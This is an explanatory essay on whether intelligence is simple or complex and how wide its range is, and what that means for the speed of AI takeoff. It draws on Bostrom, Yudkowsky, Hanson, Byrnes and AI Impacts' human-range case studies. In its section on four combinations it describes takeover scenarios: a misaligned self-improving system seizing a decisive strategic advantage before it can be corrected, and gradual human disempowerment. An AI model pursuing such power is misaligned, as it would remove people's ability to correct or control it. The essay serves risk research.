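# How the complexity and range of intelligence shape AI takeoff and existential risk

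## What do the complexity and range of intelligence mean, and why would they matter for AI risk?

Takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) at roughly human level to AI far above it. Forecasters disagree about how long it would take, what route it would follow and what danger it would bring, partly because they make different assumptions, often unstated, about the complexity and range of intelligence. Complexity refers to whether a generally intelligent system needs a few principles or a very large number of separate parts. Range refers to how far apart the possible levels of intelligence are, both among humans and above them. Someone who thinks intelligence is simple and its range is wide has reason to expect a sudden jump to superhuman machines. Someone who thinks intelligence is complex and its range is narrow will expect slow change, with a ceiling not far above the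 best human minds, and will look for the danger elsewhere.

Agreeing on definitions would remove only some of the dispute. A review from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), found that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different views of timelines and risk. One of their main disagreements is about the speed of takeoff.

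### Intelligence as the ability to reach goals

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent acts on an environment and receives an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good its situation is. Suppose the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an agent that detects the bias and changes its guess can earn more than an agent that does not. Intelligence in this sense is success at that kind of adjustment across a great many environments, whatever mechanism produces it.

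*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the resulting scale as running from the simplest reactive agents to universally optimal ones. The measure is purely theoretical, so nobody can use it directly to score a real system. IQ tests do yield scores, but these only rank a person against other people. Legg and Hutter point out that such a ranking would work poorly for machines whose performance might differ by many orders of magnitude.

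Any single scale also hides differences in kind. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises ranking humans and machines on one line, where a specialised system sits below humans although it outperforms them at its own task. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, accepts that intelligence has many dimensions but argues that it can still be compared. The quality of a house also has many dimensions, and a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. That argument works when one system is better at nearly everything. When strengths are uneven, "human level" covers a broad range, and two observers can disagree by years about when AI entered it.

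### Takeoff and the intelligence explosion

Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe the speed of takeoff as the time between the first near-human-level AI and AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* distinguishes takeoff, which concerns what happens after advanced AI arrives, from timelines, which concern when it arrives.

The best-known classification of takeoff speeds comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Katja Grace summarizes it in the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Other writers define these terms differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it lasts up to months and slow if it lasts years or more, so a five-year takeoff is slow in their terms but moderate in Bostrom's.

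Speed is only one property of a takeoff. Carlsmith distinguishes a fast takeoff from a discontinuous one, in which progress is faster than any extrapolation of past trends, and from a concentrated one, in which a single actor gets far ahead of the rest. AI progress could be very fast and still follow past trends, while several companies remain equally advanced throughout.

The idea that takeoff might reinforce itself goes back to the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a still better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

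Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote this as a formal argument and found that it depends mostly on a "proportionality thesis", the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If instead a 10 per cent gain in intelligence allowed only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, even an endless line of successors would end up only about 21 per cent above the first designer. Chalmers considers the thesis plausible because modest differences in design ability among humans already make large differences to what they build. The argument also works if intelligence is not a single measurable thing. It can be made about a capacity such as programming ability, provided that better programmers can build better programmers and that other important abilities rise along with it.

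The loop can also extend beyond one machine. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes loops in which AI improves software, chip designs or the factories that make chips. Each loop has a built-in delay. For example, training a new leading model takes about three months.

Bostrom described the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines apply to improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to turn that effort into further improvement. If both double, progress continues at the same rate. Recalcitrance is high for human organisations as a whole, since people spend vast effort on improving them and the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year. It could be very low for AI software if one last key insight arrived when everything else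 was ready. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. Grace sets out the argument step by step and does not think it holds. For Grace, the most controversial claim is that fast progress around human level would soon lead to explosive growth.

Both assumptions affect the fraction through recalcitrance. Complexity affects recalcitrance throughout the process of improvement, since a system with many independent parts needs separate work on each. Range determines how far improvement can go before recalcitrance rises so steeply that extra effort achieves almost nothing.

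### Three meanings of "complex"

The complexity of intelligence is how many independent principles, parts or pieces of knowledge a system needs to be generally intelligent. Writers on takeoff conflate several things under this term that have different consequences for the speed of takeoff.

A system may be complex because its description is long. By this standard, the ideal agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, which Hutter named AIXI, is very simple. Hutter has described it in as few as two pages. But no computer can carry out the calculations AIXI requires, so this description is not a plan for a working machine. A long description is also no great obstacle if it can be copied. Whole-brain emulation, which means running a scanned brain's structure and activity as software, would reproduce a very long description without anyone having to understand it.

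Intelligence may instead be complex because building it takes many independent discoveries. This sense matters most for the pace of research. A recipe for intelligence could be short and still take many discoveries to find. A few dozen pages would be enough to explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers took many years to work out what those pages would contain. Once somebody has found a short recipe, though, little remains to be done, and others can copy it quickly.

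The last possibility is that the principles are few but the necessary knowledge is enormous. A short learning program might need to absorb much of what humanity has written, and a good deal that nobody has written down. Bostrom thought AI might learn the written part very quickly by reading the internet. But where knowledge comes only from experiments or practical experience, the speed of those limits how fast AI can learn it.

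### The human range, the headroom and power

Range has two parts. The human range is the distance in performance between weak and outstanding humans. The headroom is the distance between the best humans and the highest level a machine could reach in practice. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. For example, AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* examines the claim, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky among others, that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny on the full scale of minds. The page offers evidence that this gap is substantial compared with the space below it, but does not address how far intelligence might extend above the human range.

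The *Superintelligence FAQ* gives an imaginary timetable that shows how the human range and the headroom above it each affect the pace of change. AI reaches the level of an average human in 2070, then takes fifty years to cross the upper half of the human range. During those years, some people are still smarter than the machines and can work with them as equals, test them and build institutions around them. AI then takes another seventy years to move through the headroom, and only the systems of 2190 might count as superintelligent. If the human range were narrower and the rate of progress stayed the same, people would have less time to work with AI as equals, even though the machines would end up just as intelligent.

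How far intelligence can exceed the human level is an open question. Chalmers defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and sees little reason to think that human cognition is close to any limit set by physics. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) considers the possibility that intelligence has an upper bound, just as chess has a perfect strategy. Machines that reached this bound could differ only in speed and available information. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that limits and bottlenecks exist but finds no reason for them to lie near the human level.

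Neither part of the range is the same as power over the world. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. The value of extra intelligence also depends on the problem. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) models agents searching for productive actions. When the remaining tasks are easy, even an agent that acts at random soon succeeds, and superintelligence makes the work only 1.8 times as fast. Intelligence gives a large advantage when there are many possible hypotheses and the evidence is noisy, but an agent then also needs many experiments, which take time in the physical world. Power could therefore grow more slowly even if the range of intelligence is wide.

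Power matters here because an existential catastrophe is at stake. Carlsmith adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of such a catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could happen through extinction or through a permanent loss of control to misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers or users did not intend.

### Four combinations

The two assumptions can be combined in four ways. Here, "wide" and "narrow" refer mainly to the headroom, because it determines whether far-superhuman systems are possible. The human range affects how much warning people get before such systems arrive.

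| | Wide range | Narrow range |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Threshold takeoff | Human-level systems spread quickly, then level off |
| Complex | Slow accumulation, emulation first, or many superhuman systems | Risk that builds up in small steps |

The grid is a tool for sorting arguments. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly sort views on AI risk by two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Each cell holds a conditional claim, which can fail because intelligence is not as the cell assumes or because the outcome does not follow. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, also from the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason the outcome might not follow. Human civilisation may have taken off only when a whole mixture of abilities had each become good enough. If so, complex intelligence can have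 a threshold too.

If intelligence is simple and its range is wide, one missing ingredient may separate unimpressive systems from vastly superhuman ones. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes describes the classic version of this scenario, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Spare computing power already installed around the world could make the jump larger. A misaligned system could then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, before anyone has a chance to correct it.

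Complex intelligence with a wide range leads to equally powerful machines, but more slowly. Many groups contribute parts, and no single discovery puts one of them far ahead. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, expects such a "soft takeoff", with many sectors of society adjusting together as AI advances in increments. If the parts prove too numerous to design, engineers might copy the brain first. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a later part of the same reading guide, that could mean a slower takeoff, because emulated people might be faster and more numerous than ordinary people without being much cleverer. A second transition to designed AI might still follow. Copying the brain first would also raise the chance of a multipolar outcome, in which many powerful systems or actors exist and none dominates. Such a world is not safe by default. Carlsmith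 observes that chimpanzees are disempowered even though no single human rules the earth.

If intelligence is simple and its range is narrow, the breakthrough comes suddenly but does not take machines far beyond human intelligence. Once one developer has the recipe, others copy it, and machines that match good human workers soon spread through the economy. The machines' intelligence then levels off, but their numbers and speed may keep growing. Chalmers expects that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would still produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. The disruption could be severe even if no machine becomes much smarter than people.

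If intelligence is complex and its range is narrow, AI systems gain abilities one at a time and stop not far above the best humans. No system suddenly tries to take over the world. The remaining danger is incremental risk, which is existential risk that builds up through many small steps as institutions hand over one decision after another and find it harder each time to take them back. David Manheim similarly distinguishes superhuman ability that humans can still understand, as in most superhuman chess, from ability beyond human understanding. If the second kind does not exist, Manheim thinks people are far more likely to end up disempowered than "eliminated in the blink of an eye".

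## Is intelligence simple or complex?

The human brain is the one system that everybody accepts as generally intelligent, so arguments about complexity usually start there. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, estimated that an adult brain has a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. But most of this complexity develops as the brain grows and learns, and engineers might need to reproduce only what it starts with.

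### The genome as an upper bound

The human genome is about 3 billion letters long. Each letter is one of four chemical bases and carries at most two bits of information, so the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The inherited instructions for building a brain have to fit into that space, along with those for every other organ. Recording even one bit for each synapse would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to list the brain's connections individually and can only hold rules for growing a brain and for changing it through experience.

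This bound covers only the initial design. It leaves out what a person learns, from language to physics, the living cell that reads the DNA and turns it into tissue, and the work of finding the design. Tomasik treats the same DNA as evidence against simplicity because it accumulated over billions of years through a vast number of evolutionary "experiments". Human engineers might not be able to test enough variations to tune a comparable design quickly.

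The genome's 750-megabyte bound still allows for a large design, equivalent to nearly 19 million lines of program code at 40 characters a line. That design could be one learning rule with a few adjustments, or it could include thousands of specialised mechanisms. The bound refutes only the view that somebody would have to specify trillions of details by hand.

### AIXI, a short formula that no computer can run

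Theory offers a far shorter description. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its environment. It keeps the programs that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it has received so far. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI then compares plans, where a plan π specifies an action for every sequence of observations that might follow. If R(q, π) is the total reward the plan would earn, up to some fixed horizon, in the environment that q describes, AIXI follows the plan that maximises

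Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, π),

with the sum running over all the remaining programs. The whole agent rests on two principles: prefer short explanations, and act for the highest expected reward.

The sum has infinitely many terms, and no general procedure can determine which programs will ever produce an output. Hutter also defined a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. It needs roughly t × 2^l steps per decision. If l is 1,000 bits, about the length of a sentence, 2^l is around 10^301, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

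Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks that coping with limited time and memory is critical to intelligence, and that general AI would be trivial without those limits. If Goertzel is right, AIXI omits the part of intelligence that might be complex. A practical agent needs shortcuts to find good explanations and plans without checking them all, and we can't tell from AIXI's formula whether it needs a few shortcuts or thousands.

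### Byrnes's case for a simple core

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that human intelligence depends on a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have not yet found. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units with roughly six layers each. Byrnes regards the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings and works with a few other structures, such as the thalamus and the basal ganglia. Evolution had little time to change the brain after the human line split from that of chimpanzees, yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets without further changes to the brain's design.

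Some biological evidence supports the idea that the cortex is uniform. In blind people, the part of the cortex that normally handles vision can take over the processing of sound. Experimenters have also redirected signals from ferrets' eyes into the hearing pathway, and the ferrets' auditory cortex learned to respond to them. But particular functions sit in much the same places in everyone's cortex, which would be surprising if all regions were interchangeable. Tomasik adds that the brain has many specialised structures outside the cortex, including the amygdala, which processes fear. Even if the cortex uses a single algorithm to recognise patterns in input, the brain may use others for other functions.

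Even if the last step to human intelligence was small, it built on a brain that had already evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and engineers have no such brain to start from. This weakens the comparison with chimpanzees. Farming and rockets also depended on culture, so they do not show what the brain can do alone. According to Tomasik, a single person isolated from society probably could not develop general relativity in a lifetime, and human achievements rest on a large body of knowledge that builds up slowly by trial and error.

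Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Byrnes's post that language models also have a simple core, but that it took years of research to develop. Another commenter imagined that the brain's algorithm combines some 20 innovations, which the genome has ample room for. Evolution proceeds by small steps that each have to be useful, so each innovation should make an AI somewhat better by itself, and each could be hard to discover. An incomplete set might produce general intelligence that is very expensive to run or that works only at the level of an unskilled person.

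Byrnes answers that an incomplete version would do nothing impressive that existing methods could not already do, so the field would barely notice it until the work was almost finished. Byrnes also points out that elegant ideas can elude people for a long time. Researchers were confused about causal inference for decades before Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework for it. This reasonably supports the claim that an undiscovered core could exist, but it does not show that the core would arrive all at once, as the sudden takeoff in Byrnes's post requires. Greenblatt's example shows that a short recipe can emerge through a long series of useful intermediate versions.

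### Yudkowsky's "complex set of principles"

In a 2002 paper, Yudkowsky argues that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles", with no single core. He blames much of AI's early failure on "physics envy", the hope that one underlying process would explain the mind as a few equations explain the motion of the planets. Researchers repeatedly picked one feature of human thought, such as logic or parallel processing, and built systems that left out nearly everything else.

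In Yudkowsky's account, a mind consists of many interdependent subsystems that perform internal jobs. He compares them to the heart, which doesn't catch prey itself but supplies the oxygen that every other organ needs. Losing it would kill a person, not just make them a slightly worse hunter. He arranges the mind's subsystems into five levels, which from bottom to top are code, sensory systems, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A system built without one of these levels would hardly work at all.

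Tomasik also thinks intelligence is complex but disagrees about this last point. He argues that human intelligence probably developed gradually, because systems that work only when every component is in place are hard to evolve. Engineers should therefore be able to build partial versions and fill the gaps with human labour or specialised software. This implies a series of useful products, whereas Yudkowsky's account allows for a long period of poor results followed by a sudden improvement.

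Language models have since undermined part of Yudkowsky's account. Their designers did not build separate subsystems for concepts or deliberation, but through training the models learned to do much of what those subsystems would do. Yudkowsky may still be right that a finished mind contains many interdependent mechanisms. But if training can produce those mechanisms, people do not have to discover them one at a time, which would make progress slow.

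### Why complexity did not lead Yudkowsky to expect a slow takeoff

Yudkowsky thought intelligence was complex but still expected it to increase very quickly once machines had it. The 2002 paper explains how both can be true. Evolution had to assemble most of the brain without the help of general intelligence, which didn't exist yet. But a human designer can plan several parts at once, and as soon as an AI has even a primitive form of general intelligence, it can use that intelligence to help build the remaining parts.

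At first, human programmers would do almost all the work, and the AI would contribute too little to matter. Later, any improvement to the AI would also improve its ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky argued that human cultural progress was no guide to the speed of this process, because culture grew while the human brain stayed roughly constant. One could not assume that an AI's growth would be at least exponential early on or at most exponential later.

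Hardware might also speed up AI takeoff. Over about 5 million years of human evolution, the capacity of the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, grew about sixfold relative to what is normal for primates. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows sixfold in 3.9 years. Yudkowsky admitted that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware but still found the comparison impressive.

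On this view, complexity delays the start of takeoff but does not slow it once it begins. A slow takeoff follows only if we also assume that people will have to keep building the parts themselves, or that AI will find the later parts much harder than the earlier ones. Complexity does not imply either assumption, so it does not determine the speed of takeoff by itself.

### Hanson on architecture and content

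Six years after that paper, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their long series of blog posts. Hanson thought foom unlikely, and he had a different kind of complexity in mind. In his view, ability comes mostly from accumulated content, meaning facts, skills and small refinements, and much less from architecture, the overall design of the system.

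Hanson's historical example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team understood the key ideas years before almost anyone else and had the kind of self-improving loop that might lead to a takeoff. But it never became radically more productive than other teams, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as the key ones, and that the small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users.

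The same reasoning led Hanson to defend Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had earlier written EURISKO, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb, and concluded from it that machines learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible, and thought it was a fantasy that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Tomasik quotes Hanson's later remark that in nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another.

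Language models are very close to what Hanson dismissed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two sides' predictions, finds that Yudkowsky was clearly right that Cyc was not promising, since the most advanced systems don't need its knowledge. Hanson had conceded part of the point by 2011.

Yudkowsky also drew support from AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he notes how simple the program was and how fast the field had moved. Within two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to far surpassing every human player. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a capable system can have a simple architecture, but Go has fixed rules and a program can generate as many practice games as it needs.

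Results on video games were more mixed. Tomasik discusses an earlier DeepMind program that learned dozens of Atari games with one unmodified design. It scored nothing at *Montezuma's Revenge*, and researchers later made progress on that game by adding a form of curiosity. It also played *Ms. Pac-Man* below human level, and Microsoft researchers beat that game two years later with a system optimised for it alone. A general method had replaced much special-purpose work, but researchers still had to address the remaining gaps individually.

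Hanson was wrong about how machines would get their content, but he had a stronger case about how much content matters. Language models are trained on text written by the sort of large community he described, and developers could acquire it cheaply because it already existed. Where people haven't written down the content a model needs, developers have to get it another way, and AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from human experts. Hanson's picture of slow accumulation may therefore fit the next stage of progress better than it fitted the last one.

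### What scaling adds

The basic recipe for a language model is short. A neural network, which is a large set of adjustable numbers, receives a passage of text and predicts what comes next. The training program compares the prediction with the actual text, shifts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a large part of everything people have written. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on problems with checkable solutions. The resulting model is much larger than the recipe. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, all set by training rather than chosen by a person. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, more than 400 times the capacity of the human genome.

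Opinions differ on how far this recipe explains intelligence. In a recorded conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky accepted GPT-3 as "some evidence" for the view of Dario Amodei, who had predicted something like it. But he did not think that simply enlarging the same design would match human performance. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, goes much further and argues that deep learning's continued success lets us regard intelligence as solved to a considerable degree.

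The short recipe could still depend on many discoveries, and the record of efficiency gains seemed to suggest that it did. One widely used estimate found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to reach the same performance in training by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If thousands of small improvements had produced this gain, the history of language models would be strong evidence that intelligence is complex.

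Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this with ablation experiments, removing important innovations from the period one at a time and measuring what was lost. At small scales, the innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total. The team's summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the overall gain to innovations that help more as computing power grows. The apparent stream of new ideas may therefore be largely the effect of bigger computers on a few old ones.

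*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives an example of how this happens. The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM around 2018. Suppose the Transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and is 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Even if developers had only enlarged the same Transformer over those seven years, the usual method of measurement would have recorded a further tenfold improvement in algorithms. Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer have added less than a factor of ten.

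Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 came from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from adjustments to particular hardware, and 8 from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them to see whether his explanation could fit the total, and did not measure them. Data is still the largest factor in his guess, which is notable because he argues that intelligence has a simple core.

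This accounting leaves out the methods developers use after the initial training, which a commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues Byrnes should have counted. These include reinforcement learning from human ratings and from problems with checkable answers. They let a small model match a larger one that lacks them, which would ordinarily count as a gain in efficiency. Training on checkable problems also made advanced mathematics and long programming tasks possible. The ablation results are also limited because an experiment on small models cannot show the value of an idea that helps only large ones.

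Other measurements give much higher rates of progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to reach an already achieved level of ability falls by a factor of 16 or 60 each year, depending on how one combines the data. It predicts a factor of about 20 for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200. But developers who are catching up can use better data and learn from the models ahead of them, so these figures don't necessarily reflect new principles. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer because the term usually includes improvements in data.

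On balance, the results favour a mixed answer. A few general principles, applied at enormous scale, can produce systems whose learned content is extremely complex. This supports Hanson's side on the importance of content and Byrnes's side on the number of principles, although these principles belong to language models, which Byrnes considers the wrong kind of system. The mixed answer does not translate directly into a forecast. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that the dependence on scale could support an argument either for or against a software-driven intelligence explosion, depending on one's other assumptions.

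### Observations that would tell the two apart

Ablation experiments on the largest models would be the most direct test of how many principles matter, provided they also covered the later stages of training. Intelligence would look simple, in the sense that matters for research, if three or four ingredients accounted for nearly all of a leading model's ability, and complex if removing any one of a hundred ingredients noticeably reduced performance. Only the leading companies could run such experiments, and they have little reason to publish the results.

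Comparing rival AI designs does not settle whether intelligence is simple or complex. Several alternatives to the Transformer, including Mamba and RWKV, now perform about as well as it does. This could mean that any reasonable design captures the same simple core. It could equally mean that design matters little compared with content, as Hanson would expect, or that all these systems share an unidentified limitation.

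The amount of data and engineering that AI needs for each new skill would be better evidence. A person who decides to run a restaurant uses the same brain and learns on the job. A developer who wants a language model to run one might collect emails and files from successful restaurants or build a simulated restaurant for practice. If the amount needed per skill keeps falling, AI is relying more on a general ability to learn. If every new occupation still needs its own large project, intelligence is complex for practical purposes, even if the underlying algorithm is short.

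Byrnes's own theory makes the bolder prediction that a new kind of AI would reach human level with a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train language models in 2022, perhaps on a single gaming graphics card. One such system would nearly settle the question in favour of simplicity. The lack of such a system so far proves little, because Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the new approach was probably 5 to 25 years away.

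Another test is whether AI can progress beyond what people have written down. Byrnes argued that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text and would therefore meet a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. AI has already passed that ceiling in mathematics, but computers can check proofs, so an AI can practise there without much human help. We would learn much more about how far a simple recipe can go without human-supplied content by seeing whether the same methods can produce new knowledge in business or experimental science, where feedback is slow and often ambiguous.

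## How wide is the human range, and how fast does AI cross it?

If Yudkowsky is right that the "village idiot" and Einstein are very close together on the full scale of minds, AI could pass through the human range almost unnoticed.

Suppose AI took fifty years to get from the level of a mouse to that of the village idiot. If the distance from the village idiot to Einstein were a hundredth as long and progress kept the same pace, AI would cover it in six months. That is barely enough time to publish a study of human-level AI, and passing a law about it would usually take longer.

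The main argument for this view is anatomical. Human brains differ very little from one another compared with how much they differ from other animals' brains, so whatever separates Einstein from the village idiot should be a small engineering change. On this account, the gap looks large only because people mostly compare themselves with other people.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that the claim involves both a gap in performance and a gap in development effort, meaning how much harder it is to build a machine at the higher level than at the lower one. AI would cross the human range quickly only if the gap in effort is small. Even then, people could differ enormously in performance.

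### How much people differ

AI Impacts concludes that the range of human performance is wide compared with the range below it, at least on tasks people care about. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Most of these researchers and students were probably already above average in their fields. For most tasks, the range also includes people who cannot do them at all. AI Impacts' impression is that these people are part of a continuous spread rather than isolated exceptions.

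It is unclear how much of this reflects intelligence. A tenfold difference in research output could come from training, persistence or a good laboratory, as AI Impacts acknowledges. The spread in Putnam scores also depends on the exam's difficulty, and an easier exam would have put the same students' scores much closer together.

### Six crossings

Another way to measure the human range is to time how long machines take to cross it. AI Impacts did this for six tasks in a series of case studies, most of them from 2020. The studies cover an earlier period of AI, when developers usually built a separate system for each task.

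| Task | Starting point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Roughly level with the world champion, 1994 | More than 33 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Top human level, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| ImageNet classification | Untrained person, about 2012 | Trained person, about 2015 | About 3 |
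| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below eye specialists, 1996 | Level with eye specialists, 2016 | 10 or 20 |

The start and end points are less firm than they appear in the table. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its start date from a chart in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. The end date is the year the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, higher than any human has ever had. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov nine years earlier, but winning one match does not prove that a program is stronger overall.

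AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) describes its data as somewhat unreliable. The crossing ends with a match in which the program Chinook drew six games against the champion Marion Tinsley but did not beat him before he withdrew because of illness.

StarCraft is a strategy game in which players command armies in real time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates the end of the crossing to when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional player MaNa by five games to none. MaNa had finished around thirteenth in that year's championship circuit, so AlphaStar had not clearly passed the best humans. Many observers also objected that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks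 they were mostly right.

Moving the starting point can change the result even more. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that programs needed more than thirty years to get from beginner to the top. Yudkowsky's two-year figure for rapid progress came from the same game. Both figures are right, because programs spent decades at amateur level and then crossed the professional range very quickly.

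ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and a program gets five guesses at what each picture shows. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person and only 3 more to match a trained one. In chess, by contrast, the first complete program already played at about beginner level, and programs then took 49 years to cross the human range.

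The difference is probably because "untrained" means different things in the two tasks. A chess beginner has almost no relevant experience, so the human range starts near the bottom of the scale. An adult new to ImageNet has already spent a lifetime recognising objects. The human range may therefore be wide for skills that few people practise and narrow for those that everyone uses daily.

The medical case covers only the top of the range. Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by high blood sugar, from images of the back of the eye. A good test needs both high sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) and high specificity (the share of healthy eyes it clears). Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* takes 82 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity as the expert standard. The first algorithm, in 1996, detected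 88.4 per cent of cases, more than the average expert, but cleared only 83.5 per cent of healthy eyes. Google's algorithm of late 2016 reached 97.5 per cent sensitivity and 93.4 per cent specificity. Johnson says the crossing took about ten years, although these two algorithms are twenty years apart. Even the later one was slightly below the expert average on specificity, so the date of the crossing depends on how one weighs missed cases against false alarms.

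These cases suggest that machines don't always cross the human range quickly. But four of the six are games, and AI Impacts warns that general intelligence may behave differently. More recent crossings can also be much faster. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best AI models took six months to go from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty.

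### Why human differences reveal little about AI progress

AI Impacts also concludes that we can learn very little about how fast AI will improve from the wide variation among people. People would differ noticeably whether intelligence was easy or hard to increase, so their differences don't support either possibility.

Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so a population always carries some. If some of these mutations impair the brain, people will differ in ability even though their brains share one design. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this does not mean that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Similarly, small defects could separate an average mind from an outstanding one, but engineers could not learn from those defects how to go further. As an extreme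 example, AI Impacts notes that a brain-dead person's brain often has much the same architecture as a living person's, which does not imply that an AI at the first level is close to the second.

Practice can produce the same effect without any defect. Someone who has played chess every day since childhood will easily beat an equally gifted person who learned the rules last week. If most human differences come from practice, a machine could cross the range without new ideas, by training for longer. Training would be quick in games, where practice is easy to get, but could be slow in medicine or management.

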